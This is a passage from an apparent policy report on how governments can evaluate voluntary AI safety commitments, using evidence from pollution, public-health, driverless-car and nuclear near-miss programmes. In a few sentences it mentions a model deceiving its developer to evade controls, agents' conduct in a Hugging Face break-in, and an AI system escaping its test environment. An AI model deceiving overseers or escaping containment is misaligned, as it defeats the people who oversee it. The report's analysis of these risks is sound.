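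Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knew and when. The OpenAI staff who reportedly warned about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in had information that no outside test would have produced. One person usually sees only part of a company and may have a grievance, so an evaluator should treat a disclosure as a lead and look for documents that confirm it. The number of disclosures is also a poor guide, because a year without whistleblowers may mean that staff have nothing to report or that they are afraid.

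Companies can reduce that fear by contract. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. An evaluator can ask every signatory for its standard exit agreement and a written promise that staff may speak to officials. Staff still need legal protection in case a company breaks that promise and dismisses them. Guardrails for growth lists weak whistleblower protection among Britain's ten gaps. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which leaves out contractors and many engineers.

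### Reports that other laws compel

SB 53 and the EU AI Act require developers to report certain incidents. A government with no such law can use these reports to check what companies tell it voluntarily.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Main triggers | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights |
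| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Without undue delay, with limits of 2 to 15 days in a voluntary code |
| Duty to report near misses | None | None |

Suppose a signatory tells the British government that it had no serious incidents in 2027. The evaluator asks for copies of everything the company filed in California and Brussels that year. If the copies include two incident reports, either the definitions differ or the voluntary report was incomplete, and the company should explain which. If the company will not hand over copies, the evaluator records a refusal. California's office must also publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. If the total exceeds the number of incidents that companies have disclosed voluntarily, at least one developer has reported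 an incident to the state that it did not disclose voluntarily.

The check will miss most early warnings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of the two laws which found that neither requires developers to report near misses. Neither law adds up related incidents that are each too small to count. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether SB 53 required a report depends on whether the agents' conduct counted as deceiving OpenAI. The two laws also define harm differently, so a company can report an incident under one and legally not report it under the other. An evaluator cannot expect much from other countries' laws either, since only the EU, among the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

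Both laws do apply to developers that avoided the voluntary regime. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which outsiders otherwise almost never see. Companies must also disclose information when they offer shares, so an evaluator should compare what a signatory tells investors, for instance in Anthropic's prospectus, with what it tells the government.

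### Companies that did not sign

Evaluators can study a publicly downloadable model without anyone's consent. The Commons committee worries that such models, many of them Chinese, are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. By testing them, evaluators can learn how much dangerous ability is available outside the regime, and whether a signatory's precautions still matter when a criminal can get the same help elsewhere.

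Models that a company offers only through a paid service are harder to test. An official can buy access like any customer, but the terms of use may forbid attempts to defeat the safeguards, and the company can close the account. A non-signatory may well agree to let official testers in without joining the whole regime, and asking takes little effort. A model that a foreign company keeps to itself will usually stay hidden until the company releases it, an insider talks or something goes wrong.

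## Estimating what would have happened without the regime

A government cannot tell whether a voluntary regime changed anything unless it estimates what companies would have done without the regime. Testers, auditors and foreign filings cannot supply this counterfactual, because they show only what a company does under the regime. Evaluators usually estimate it from a company's own past or from companies that made no promise. Both methods can mislead badly when applied to voluntary schemes, and the best evidence of how they do so comes from American pollution programmes and English pledges on food and alcohol.

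### Why simple comparisons mislead

Because companies choose whether to join a voluntary regime, it can fill up with those that already planned to improve and so lose nothing by promising to. The regime then looks more effective than it is. It can also look less effective than it is, because companies with bad records may join for advice or to deflect criticism. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their work on the chemical industry, that nobody can know the direction of this bias in advance.

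An existing trend can also make a scheme look effective when it isn't. If an industry has cut its emissions by 5 per cent a year for a decade, a scheme that starts in year 11 should get no credit for another 5 per cent cut that year.

Fear of a law may also explain an improvement. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) reviews the American research and cites one federal programme in which the threat of regulation helped explain cuts by both participants and non-participants. A minister who drops a bill because such a scheme has succeeded may lose the improvement.

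Finally, companies outside a scheme may copy those inside, or react to the same letter from the government. Griffiths and colleagues found such a reaction in Ohio. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest emitters of toxic chemicals to set their own five-year reduction goals. Of these, 44 joined, as did nine uninvited plants. The researchers matched participants with similar non-participants and compared emissions before and after the launch. Invited plants significantly cut their air emissions whether or not they joined. A likely reason is that the plants learned from the letter that the state regarded them as top polluters.

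The method used in Ohio, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before)

The estimated effect of a voluntary regime depends on which non-members its members are compared with. In an invented example, every group of plants starts at 100 units of pollution. Plants that join a voluntary scheme fall to 70, plants that decline an invitation fall to 80, and plants that were never invited fall to 95. The scheme's estimated effect is a cut of 10 units if members are compared with the plants that declined, but 25 if they are compared with the uninvited plants. An AI developer that turned down a government's invitation to sign is a similarly poor stand-in for one that never heard of the regime.

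### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to chief executives asking them to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out, and none had to accept a target of its own. The agency announced that the country had reached the 50 per cent goal in 1994, a year early.

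The starting year flattered the programme, because companies had three years of cuts behind them before the first letter went out. The comparison with non-participants is no simpler. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, give the raw falls in emissions of the 17 chemicals between 1991 and 1995 for several groups:

| Group compared | Participants | Non-participants |
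|---|---|---|
| 368 publicly traded firms | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All 7,430 firms in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| 2,034 plants owned by participating, publicly traded firms | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| All 6,811 plants owned by participating firms | 52.3% | 39.5% |

Depending on the row, participants did slightly worse than the rest or almost 13 percentage points better. Economists then tried to remove the biases and still disagreed. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. They corrected for the kinds of firm that chose to join and found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in releases. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, covered 19 industry groups and two more years. They concluded that the fall came from an independent trend and would have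 happened without the programme. (Madhu Khanna wrote the first paper and Neha Khanna the second.)

Their 2011 study narrowed the comparison to 2,034 plants whose owners had all joined, of which only 126 had made a commitment of their own. The committed plants cut emissions significantly more than the others in only one of the three main versions of the analysis, the one that took account of government inspections. When the researchers added plants whose owners had not joined, the effect was not significant in any version.

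However, a result that is not statistically significant does not show that the effect was zero. A rough 95 per cent range around the first of these estimates runs from a cut of 75 per cent to a rise of 29 per cent. Even with 126 committed plants and almost 2,000 others, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish a large success from a failure.

Researchers were still disputing the programme's effect in 2012, more than 15 years after it ended. In *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, published that year, Bi and Madhu Khanna found that participants cut releases significantly faster, though the effect weakened when they used data on firms instead of plants. Vidovic and Neha Khanna applied the method of an earlier version of that paper to their own data and got weak evidence that participants' emissions had risen.

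All these researchers could use mandatory reports, which evaluators of AI regimes lack. American law required factories to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined, so participants could not choose which figures to reveal. By contrast, the US Department of Energy's register of greenhouse gas cuts relied on voluntary reports. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study which found that companies on that register increased their emissions while non-participants reduced theirs.

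### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, in response to the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India. Every member had to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution, and chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment. Until 2002 the scheme required no outside certification, and it did not penalise members for failing to carry out the codes.

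Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the first major statistical test in 2000, using data on about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger summarise it, members improved more slowly than non-members before correction for who had joined. When King and Lenox compared firms with themselves over time, which removes fixed differences between joiners and others, they found no significant effect. Few plants changed membership status during the period, so this estimate was imprecise.

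*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses instrumental variables to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. An instrument is something that makes a company more likely to join but has no other effect on the plant being studied. In the paper's example, a company's New Jersey plant is under local pressure to clean up. That gives the whole company more reason to join, so its Louisiana plant ends up in the scheme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the scheme comes closer to an experiment than simply comparing members with non-members.

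They applied this to 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of normal progress. Their earlier version, with 2,735 plants, found no reduction on average, and only some of its analyses showed an increase, of 7 to 9 per cent relative to plant size. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the scheme reduced pollution. One plausible reason is that membership reassured regulators and campaigners, who then put less pressure on members.

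The same scheme may have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants and concluded that membership made accidents less likely. If both results are right, the scheme increased pollution but reduced accidents, and an evaluator who measured only one of these would have misjudged it. Companies may well work harder to prevent accidents because an explosion can also destroy their own plant.

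The nearest precedent for the auditors in the White House accord is the outside certification that Responsible Care made compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect of certification on the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that auditors will reduce harm.

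### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

The English government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in March 2011. Companies and other organisations made pledges on alcohol, food, physical activity and health at work. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Each partner signed at least one collective pledge, published a plan for carrying it out and reported every year. Partners that failed to deliver faced no consequences. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign before the launch, partly because the government had not said what it would do if the alcohol pledges failed.

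The Department of Health paid for an independent evaluation by a team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The evaluators first drew up a theory of change, which they called a logic model. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Petticrew, Eastmure and colleagues, 2013) traces the Deal from the first meetings, through the agreement and delivery of pledges, to changes in shops and workplaces, then in what people ate and drank, and finally in the health of the population. The early steps were easy to check, but evidence on the later ones would take years.

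The exercise also showed that most of the pledges were too vague, or too remote from health, to evaluate. The evaluators wrote that Lansley's claim that pledges would work faster than a law depended on "an imaginary counterfactual", and they doubted that companies that had not carried out a pledge would make a reliable comparison. They also quoted the health economist Martin Buxton's warning that it is always too early to evaluate "until suddenly it's too late".

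### Would each pledge have happened anyway?

Without a good comparison group, the team judged the counterfactual one activity at a time. For the alcohol pledges, they read the partners' published plans and progress reports, and used a coding scheme they had designed and validated to decide whether the Deal could have caused each activity. According to London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response* (2015), the 432 activities divided as follows:

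| Judgement | Activities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly motivated by the Deal | 49 | 11% |
| Possibly motivated by the Deal | 104 | 24% |
| Already done or under way when the Deal started | 279 | 65% |

The Deal therefore prompted between 11 and 35 per cent of the actions its alcohol partners listed. Most of the actions it did prompt were probably weak, because three quarters of the pledges only gave consumers information or choice, which has little effect on drinking. *The Public Health Responsibility deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) found that companies which claimed to be removing alcohol from the market had mostly launched new, weaker drinks and left the existing ones as strong as before. The share of signatories that sent in a progress report also fell, from 92 per cent in 2013 to 75 per cent in 2014, and about one report in seven was identical to the previous year's.

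The Portman Group, which speaks for the drinks industry, accused the evaluators of campaigning against voluntary agreements and of ignoring official data showing the Deal's achievements. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) replied in *Knai and colleagues' response to comments of the Portman Group* that they had systematically examined the partners' own data. They also cited their earlier review, which had set out what makes voluntary agreements effective: clear, measurable targets that go beyond business as usual, and penalties for missing them.

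The coding was supported by interviews with 50 people, most of them from partner organisations, in *An evaluation of the Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Durand, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015). Many had chosen pledges that matched what they were already doing or that they were sure they could meet. One business said of its pledges on calorie labels and trans fats that "we were already doing it, so why not sign to it?" Some partners did change what they did. One said that it now published staff absence figures because of the Deal, and others had brought plans forward or started to monitor them properly.

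Those last answers show a weakness in the coding. An activity already under way in 2011 counts as adding nothing, even if the Deal made it happen two years sooner. The coding also relies on what companies wrote, so if a company had never published its earlier plans, the Deal could appear to have inspired them. The first error understates the Deal's effect and the second overstates it, but neither seems large enough to turn 11 per cent into a success.

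### Salt and the choice of baseline

The food evaluation that traced the Deal's effects furthest came from a separate team at Imperial College London and other universities. Before the Deal, England had a different voluntary scheme for salt. The Food Standards Agency, an official body independent of the health department, published targets for 85 types of food in 2006. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* describes how the agency kept a databank of salt levels in products and tracked how much salt people ate through repeated national urine surveys. The Deal gave the food industry more freedom to set and monitor its own targets.

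*Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues) uses an interrupted time series, which compares the trends before and after a policy change and assumes the earlier trend would have continued without the change. From 2003 to 2010, men's daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year and women's by 0.12. After 2011 the annual falls slowed to 0.11 and 0.07 grams. By 2018 men were eating about 0.6 grams a day more than they would have if the earlier trend had continued.

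In a simulation of the English population, the extra salt attributed to the Deal caused about 9,900 additional cases of cardiovascular disease (range 6,700 to 13,000) and 1,500 additional cases of stomach cancer (range 510 to 2,300) between 2011 and 2018, at a cost of around £160 million. If nothing changed, there could be another 26,000 cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer from 2019 to 2025.

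These estimates assume that salt intake would have kept falling at the old pace. Food companies may have made the easiest cuts first, in which case the decline would have slowed somewhat anyway. *Estimated reductions in cardiovascular and gastric cancer disease burden through salt policies* (Kypridemos, Guzman-Castillo and colleagues, 2017) estimated the effect of all salt policy since 2003, using a baseline in which intake stayed at its 2003 level. If an evaluator of the Deal likewise assumed that men's intake would have stayed at its 2011 level, the Deal would be credited with a cut of almost 0.8 grams a day by 2018, whereas the same urine samples measured against the old trend imply that it left intake 0.6 grams too high.

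The trend is the better baseline because a well-monitored scheme was already producing it. The result suggests that a voluntary scheme with independent targets and measurement did better than one in which the industry had more control of both. It isn't evidence against voluntary regimes in general, since the earlier scheme was voluntary too.

### How long the answers took

| Finding | Date | Years after launch |
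|---|---|---|
| Logic model: most pledges cannot be evaluated as written | June 2013 | 2 |
| Alcohol: 65% of activities already done or under way | March 2015 | 4 |
| Interviews: partners chose safe or existing activities | 2015 | 4 |
| The Deal as a whole did not meet its objectives | 2018 | 7 |
| Salt: extra cases of disease | 2019 | 8 |

*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018), the last assessment of the whole scheme, concluded that the partners' own interests had largely determined which pledges existed and who signed them. It came too late to improve the Deal, which the government had quietly wound down from 2015, although 776 organisations had signed up by March 2016 (Bekker, Mays and colleagues, 2018, *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*).

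Some of this delay was unavoidable, because nobody can measure a slower fall in salt intake without several years of samples. But the alcohol pledges were visibly vague on the day of the launch, and the coding relied mainly on the partners' plans. Many of those plans were available early, so a team with its method ready could probably have reported within the first year.

The broadest comparison of voluntary and binding food policies also covers the Deal. Blanchard, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and policy processes of regulatory, voluntary and partnership policies*, reviewed 483 studies of real policies for the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds health research in England. They concluded that regulation appears to be the most effective approach, and that voluntary industry schemes and partnerships have limited effect. Where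 studies compared participants in voluntary schemes with non-participants, most results were inconclusive or worse for the participants.

Few studies compared a law with a voluntary scheme for the same problem, so the ranking is weaker than it sounds. The studies of company-led schemes each compared companies at a single point in time instead of following the same ones through the change, so they can't separate a scheme's effect from the kind of company that joined. Voluntary cuts in salt and trans fats generally worked, though bans on trans fats looked more promising. Taxes on salty food were an exception to the success of regulation. For AI, the review supports a modest presumption that a law will do more than a voluntary scheme, which evidence about a particular regime could overturn.

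### What works with six to twenty companies

The pollution studies needed thousands of plants, but the White House accord has only six signatories and the Seoul commitments have 20. An evaluator needs designs that work with so few signatories and can at least detect when a regime has no effect.

**Dated baselines** come first because the other designs depend on them. For the accord, the date is 28 September 2026, the day before the signing. An evaluator can still ask each company for documents that existed on that day, such as the organisation chart of its safety team, its contracts with outside testers, the terms of its board committees and its budget for 2027. These are more reliable than a manager's memory because companies did not write them for the evaluator. For a new regime, the government should collect these documents before it announces the promises.

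**Pledge-by-pledge coding** transfers almost unchanged from the Responsibility Deal. Five promises with December and January deadlines and six companies make 30 entries, and two people could code them separately in a few weeks. For the promise to hire an outside auditor, the codes might be:

| Code | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Already happening | An outside body was assessing the company's controls before 29 September 2026 |
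| Planned anyway | A budget or board paper from before that date provides for an audit |
| Possibly prompted | No earlier trace, but a law, insurer or customer also wanted an audit |
| Clearly prompted | No earlier trace or other demand, and internal papers give the accord as the reason |
| Kept up | The company was about to stop, and papers show that it continued because of the accord |

Anthropic would fall at least partly under the first code, since METR had already reviewed one of its risk reports by May 2026. The Deal's evaluators had no equivalent of the last code, but evaluators of an AI regime need one. Several developers weakened their pledges to pause dangerous work in 2026, so a promise that only stops a company from abandoning a precaution may be valuable. Companies will be tempted to claim this code, and evaluators should accept it only with evidence written at the time. For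 the few entries that matter most, such as a delayed release, process tracing can test the claim more thoroughly.

Evaluators should publish the whole sheet, not just a count, since one model held back because of the accord would matter more than 29 renamed committees.

**Staggered signing** lets a government compare companies that have joined with those that have not joined yet. The White House commitments of 2023 are poorly suited to this method, even though companies signed in three waves. The first two waves were only two months apart, too little time for most companies to release a new model, and the only company in the third, Apple, was hardly comparable with OpenAI. Companies also choose when to sign, and those about to join may already have changed their behaviour.

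A government could do better by deliberately staggering a duty. Some companies will have to wait for their audits anyway, because few firms can do the work. Suppose officials draw lots to decide which three of the six go first. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so if audits make no difference, the chance that the three audited companies turn out to be the best three on a measure fixed in advance is 1 in 20. That is 5 per cent, the usual limit for calling a result significant, so a perfect result would only just qualify and anything less would not. With four companies out of eight, the chance falls to 1 in 70. The companies would have to agree to the draw, and half would go without an audit for several months longer than necessary, which is hard to defend if one of them is about to release a dangerous model.

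**Synthetic comparison** estimates what a signatory would have done without the regime from a weighted mix of companies outside it. If 60 per cent of one company's record and 40 per cent of another's closely matched the signatory's before it signed, the same mix of their later records provides the estimate. The method needs a long record of the same measure for every company, and few such records exist for AI. It also needs enough outsiders. Evaluators test the result by repeating the comparison for each outsider as if it had signed, then checking whether the gap between the real signatory and its mix is unusually large. With four outsiders, a signatory that the regime had not affected would still show the largest gap one time in five.

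Comparing models within each company may be more promising. The White House commitments of 2023 covered only models more powerful than those available that summer, so an evaluator could compare how a company tested covered and uncovered models before and after it signed. This comparison would fail if the company moved testers off the uncovered models to meet its commitments, or if it improved testing for all its models at once.

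### Laws elsewhere contaminate the comparison

The EU AI Act has bound frontier developers since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has done so since January 2026, whether or not they have made voluntary promises.

Laws that overlap with voluntary commitments can push an estimate in either direction. A British evaluator who compares 2024 with 2026 will see many more published frameworks and may credit the Seoul commitments with documents that California now requires. If the evaluator compares signatories with non-signatories in 2026, the law will have moved both groups towards the same standard, and the commitments may appear to have added nothing even if they were useful in 2024. The commitments may also have shaped the laws, which would make them more valuable than either comparison suggests.

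The simplest remedy is to add two columns to the coding sheet, one for whether any law requires the promised action from this company and one for when that requirement began. Evaluators can then look for the regime's effect where no law applies, or before one did. For safety frameworks, that means concentrating on 2024 and the first half of 2025. Some effect of pending laws will remain, because companies prepare before a law takes effect, and a bill can influence them even if it never passes. While Congress debates the SAFE AI Act, an evaluator in Washington can't tell how much of the signatories' good behaviour is due to the accord and how much to the hope of avoiding the bill.

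### When a government can skip the question

Whether a regime contributed anything (additionality) is a separate question from whether the remaining risk is acceptable (sufficiency). The 33/50 programme and the English salt scheme show, in different ways, that the answer to one can be yes while the answer to the other is no.

The 33/50 programme reached its national target a year early, in 1994, but economists argued for two decades about whether it had caused any of the fall. A government that only wanted to halve the amount of those chemicals in the environment had achieved its goal by then. The salt scheme that preceded the Responsibility Deal probably did a lot of good but fell short of its target. It aimed to cut average intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 by 2010, which required a fall of 0.5 grams a year. Men's intake was falling by 0.20 grams a year and women's by 0.12. Anyone could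 have calculated this shortfall in 2010, nine years before the estimate of what the scheme's successor had added.

Suppose a government will tolerate a 1 per cent yearly chance of some AI catastrophe, and that the chance is 6 per cent without the regime and 4 per cent with it. The regime has removed a third of the risk, which is an excellent result for a voluntary scheme, but the risk is still four times what the government will accept. A law would address the 4 per cent that remains after the companies' efforts, though companies may object that it punishes their success.

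| | Remaining risk is acceptable | Remaining risk is too high |
|---|---|---|
| **The regime made a difference** | Keep it | Add binding rules and keep the parts that work |
| **The regime made no difference** | Let it lapse, after finding out what keeps the risk low | Replace it with binding rules |

In the right-hand column, the government has to act whether or not the regime has made a difference. To decide whether the public needs more protection than the regime provides, it needs to know only whether the current protection is sufficient, so waiting for an estimate of the regime's effect only uses up lead time.

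One good objection to this is that a regime that is working may soon work well enough to make a law unnecessary by the time it takes effect. The government would have reason to wait if the regime looked likely to bring the risk below the limit before a law could. Evidence of what the regime itself has achieved would help with that forecast, but the government can draft the bill in the meantime and drop it if the regime does bring the risk down in time.

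Another objection is that a law might do no better. If the danger comes from a developer outside the country's jurisdiction, binding rules at home could leave the 4 per cent unchanged. This is a legitimate counterfactual question, but it is about what a law would achieve, and research into what the voluntary regime achieved would not answer it.

A finding of sufficiency can also mislead in the cases on the left-hand side of the table. When the risk is low mainly because models are still limited, as METR judged to be the case for Anthropic's, a government should ask whether the risk will stay acceptable for at least as long as a law would take to pass and come into force. It needs to know what is keeping the risk low, even if it never learns whether the regime contributed.

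A government does need to know what the regime added when the risk is low and it wants to drop the regime, copy it for another technology or cite it as an achievement. It also needs some evidence of this when it writes the replacement, because a law that repeats promises companies were already keeping will add as little as the regime did. The coding sheet provides enough evidence for drafting. Entries marked "already happening" can become legal duties almost at once, since companies will need little time to comply, and drafters can concentrate on the precautions that no company took until asked.

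## Reading the data when serious harm is rare

To judge whether the risk under a voluntary regime is acceptable, a government has to estimate it. The record of serious harm from frontier AI is nearly empty, and such a record supports much weaker conclusions about the risk than most people expect.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that every release of a frontier model has the same chance, p, of leading to serious harm, and that releases do not affect one another. The chance that n releases in a row cause no serious harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large p could be before such a record became surprising, and by convention they call a record surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The largest p that survives this test is the 95 per cent upper bound. It solves

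(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 40 releases have caused no serious harm, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of serious harm at about 3/40, or 7.5 per cent per release (the exact equation gives 7.2). Forty safe releases therefore do not rule out a chance of about one in 13 that the next one causes serious harm.

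Counting years without a disaster gives even weaker evidence. The approximation fails when n = 1, but the exact equation gives p = 0.95, so one year without a disaster rules out only a yearly chance above 95 per cent. To show that the yearly chance was below 1 per cent, the tolerable limit in the earlier example, a government would need about 300 years without a disaster.

Doctors have made the same mistake. Some surgeons were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

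Evaluators should not use the upper bound as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that the 95 per cent bound may backfire in later calculations. For example, a company with ten clean releases has an upper bound of 26 per cent, and one with 40 has a bound of 7 per cent, so ranking companies by upper bound mostly reflects how many models each company has released. Adding bounds together is worse because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, the pessimism compounds. If six companies have ten clean releases each, adding their bounds suggests 1.6 serious events if each releases one more model. Treating the 60 releases as one record gives a bound of 5 per cent per release, or 0.3 events across the next six.

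A best guess needs a prior, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule. After 40 releases without serious harm, two standard priors meant to assume almost nothing give estimates of 2.4 per cent and 1.2 per cent for the risk per release, so the choice of prior can double the estimate. The prior should include any real knowledge, such as test results for the model.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

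The same problem arises with automated cars, even though the data are far better. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a study for the US research institute RAND, calculates how far such cars would have to travel to prove that they were as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

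That is the easiest case. If the cars do sometimes kill people, but 20 per cent less often than human drivers do, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance (the test's statistical power) of demonstrating the difference.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
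| No more than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The table shows that evidence arrives sooner for more common events, and the record since 2016 supports this. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That distance is almost as large as the smallest figure in the table's column for deaths. In Atlanta, its cars had driven 5.4 million miles, over which Waymo expected human drivers to have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 30 per cent of the time, so having no such crashes there would have been only weak evidence that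 Waymo's cars were safer. By contrast, the reduction in injury crashes of all severities was already statistically significant.

AI evaluators have a harder task than the car researchers, who had a human benchmark and an agreed unit of exposure, the mile. If frontier developers together released 32 models a year, it would take more than nine years without a single case of serious harm to show that the chance of such harm was below 1 per cent per release. Evaluators therefore need to count more common events, and near misses are the obvious candidates.

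### Adding up near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked this way since 1979. It set up its accident sequence precursor programme shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, when it urgently wanted to know how close other plants had come to a similar accident. The procedure has four steps:

1. Plants report certain failures and deviations to the NRC, as the law requires.
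2. Screeners discard the reports that clearly posed little danger, usually about 85 per cent of them.
3. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the plant to estimate the probability that the event would have ended in damage to the reactor core, given what had already failed and what still worked. If a safety system was out of order but nothing else went wrong, they estimate how much its absence raised the probability.
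4. An event that reaches a set threshold, generally one in a million, counts as a precursor. The NRC adds up the probabilities for the year and divides by the number of years of reactor operation.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024, 24 of which went to analysts, and the agency identified ten precursors. No reactor core was damaged, so a count of accidents would have been zero, but the agency still had ten measured events to learn from.

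The same arithmetic works for AI. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose signatories report 30 near misses in a year, and experts judge that each had a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a serious event. The expected number of serious events is

30 × 1/50 = 0.6

If 30 near misses a year each have a 2 per cent chance of becoming a serious event, one will happen about every 20 months on average. If the near misses are independent, the chance of at least one serious event during the year is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 per cent, so the year is more likely than not to pass without one. Adding up the near misses would give a government good reason to worry even in a year with no serious harm.

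The answer depends heavily on the experts' judgement:

| Invented assumption about the 30 near misses | Expected serious events |
|---|---|
| Each had a 1 in 200 chance | 0.15 |
| Each had a 1 in 50 chance | 0.6 |
| Each had a 1 in 10 chance | 3 |
| Two had a 1 in 5 chance and 28 had a 1 in 500 chance | 0.46 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. Between 2015 and 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors, and two of them, both losses of outside electrical power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. An evaluator with limited time should focus on the few worst near misses, since a mistake about the other 28 would hardly change the total.

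### What the method assumes

A sum of near misses is accurate only if companies report them. Sattison (2004) explains in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the nuclear industry was unique because the law already required plants to report. The NRC also keeps inspectors permanently at every plant and the penalties are severe, so compliance is "virtually absolute". A voluntary AI regime has no such reporting law, permanent inspectors or penalties. If companies report only half of their near misses, and the other half are equally dangerous, the true total in the example is 1.2 serious events a year.

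The method also needs a credible account of how a near miss turns into a disaster. Nuclear engineers have detailed models of each plant. For catastrophic AI risks, experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key numbers, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling (2026)*. After an AI system gets out of its test environment, three more things might have to go wrong before anyone is hurt, or only one. Two competent analysts could therefore differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of the risk.

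Near-miss records also cannot cover dangers that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation (2025)* calls this the central limitation of current risk analysis. It proposes having one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities. Evaluators could divide the work on near misses in the same way, with one team describing how each event could have continued and another estimating the chances without seeing the first team's opinions about likelihood.

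Early estimates will probably be crude. The first precursor study, which covered 1969 to 1979, put the frequency of severe core damage at 2.3 per thousand reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have severe core damage about every four years, but no American commercial reactor has had any since Three Mile Island. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was a fourteenth as high. Sattison credits real improvements at the plants, but he also warns against reading overall trends from these reports because the selection rules and models kept changing. In its first years, an AI version of the study would be better at ranking near misses than at estimating a yearly risk. Evaluators should keep the original case files and recalculate old years whenever the method changes, so that the estimates stay comparable.

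Some weaknesses last for years before anyone finds them. Of the 90 faulty conditions that the NRC counted as precursors between 2009 and 2018, 23 had existed for at least a decade, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019). The agency adds the risk of such a fault to the year it was discovered and to every full year it was present. An AI evaluator should do the same, so that a containment flaw found in December 2027 but present since January also raises the risk totals for the earlier quarters.

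### Stopping when the evidence suffices

If officials apply an ordinary statistical test to an indicator every quarter and act as soon as the result is clearly bad, they run a substantial risk of acting on a false alarm. When nothing has changed, each test at the 5 per cent level still has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, so eight separate quarterly tests have a 34 per cent chance of raising at least one in two years.

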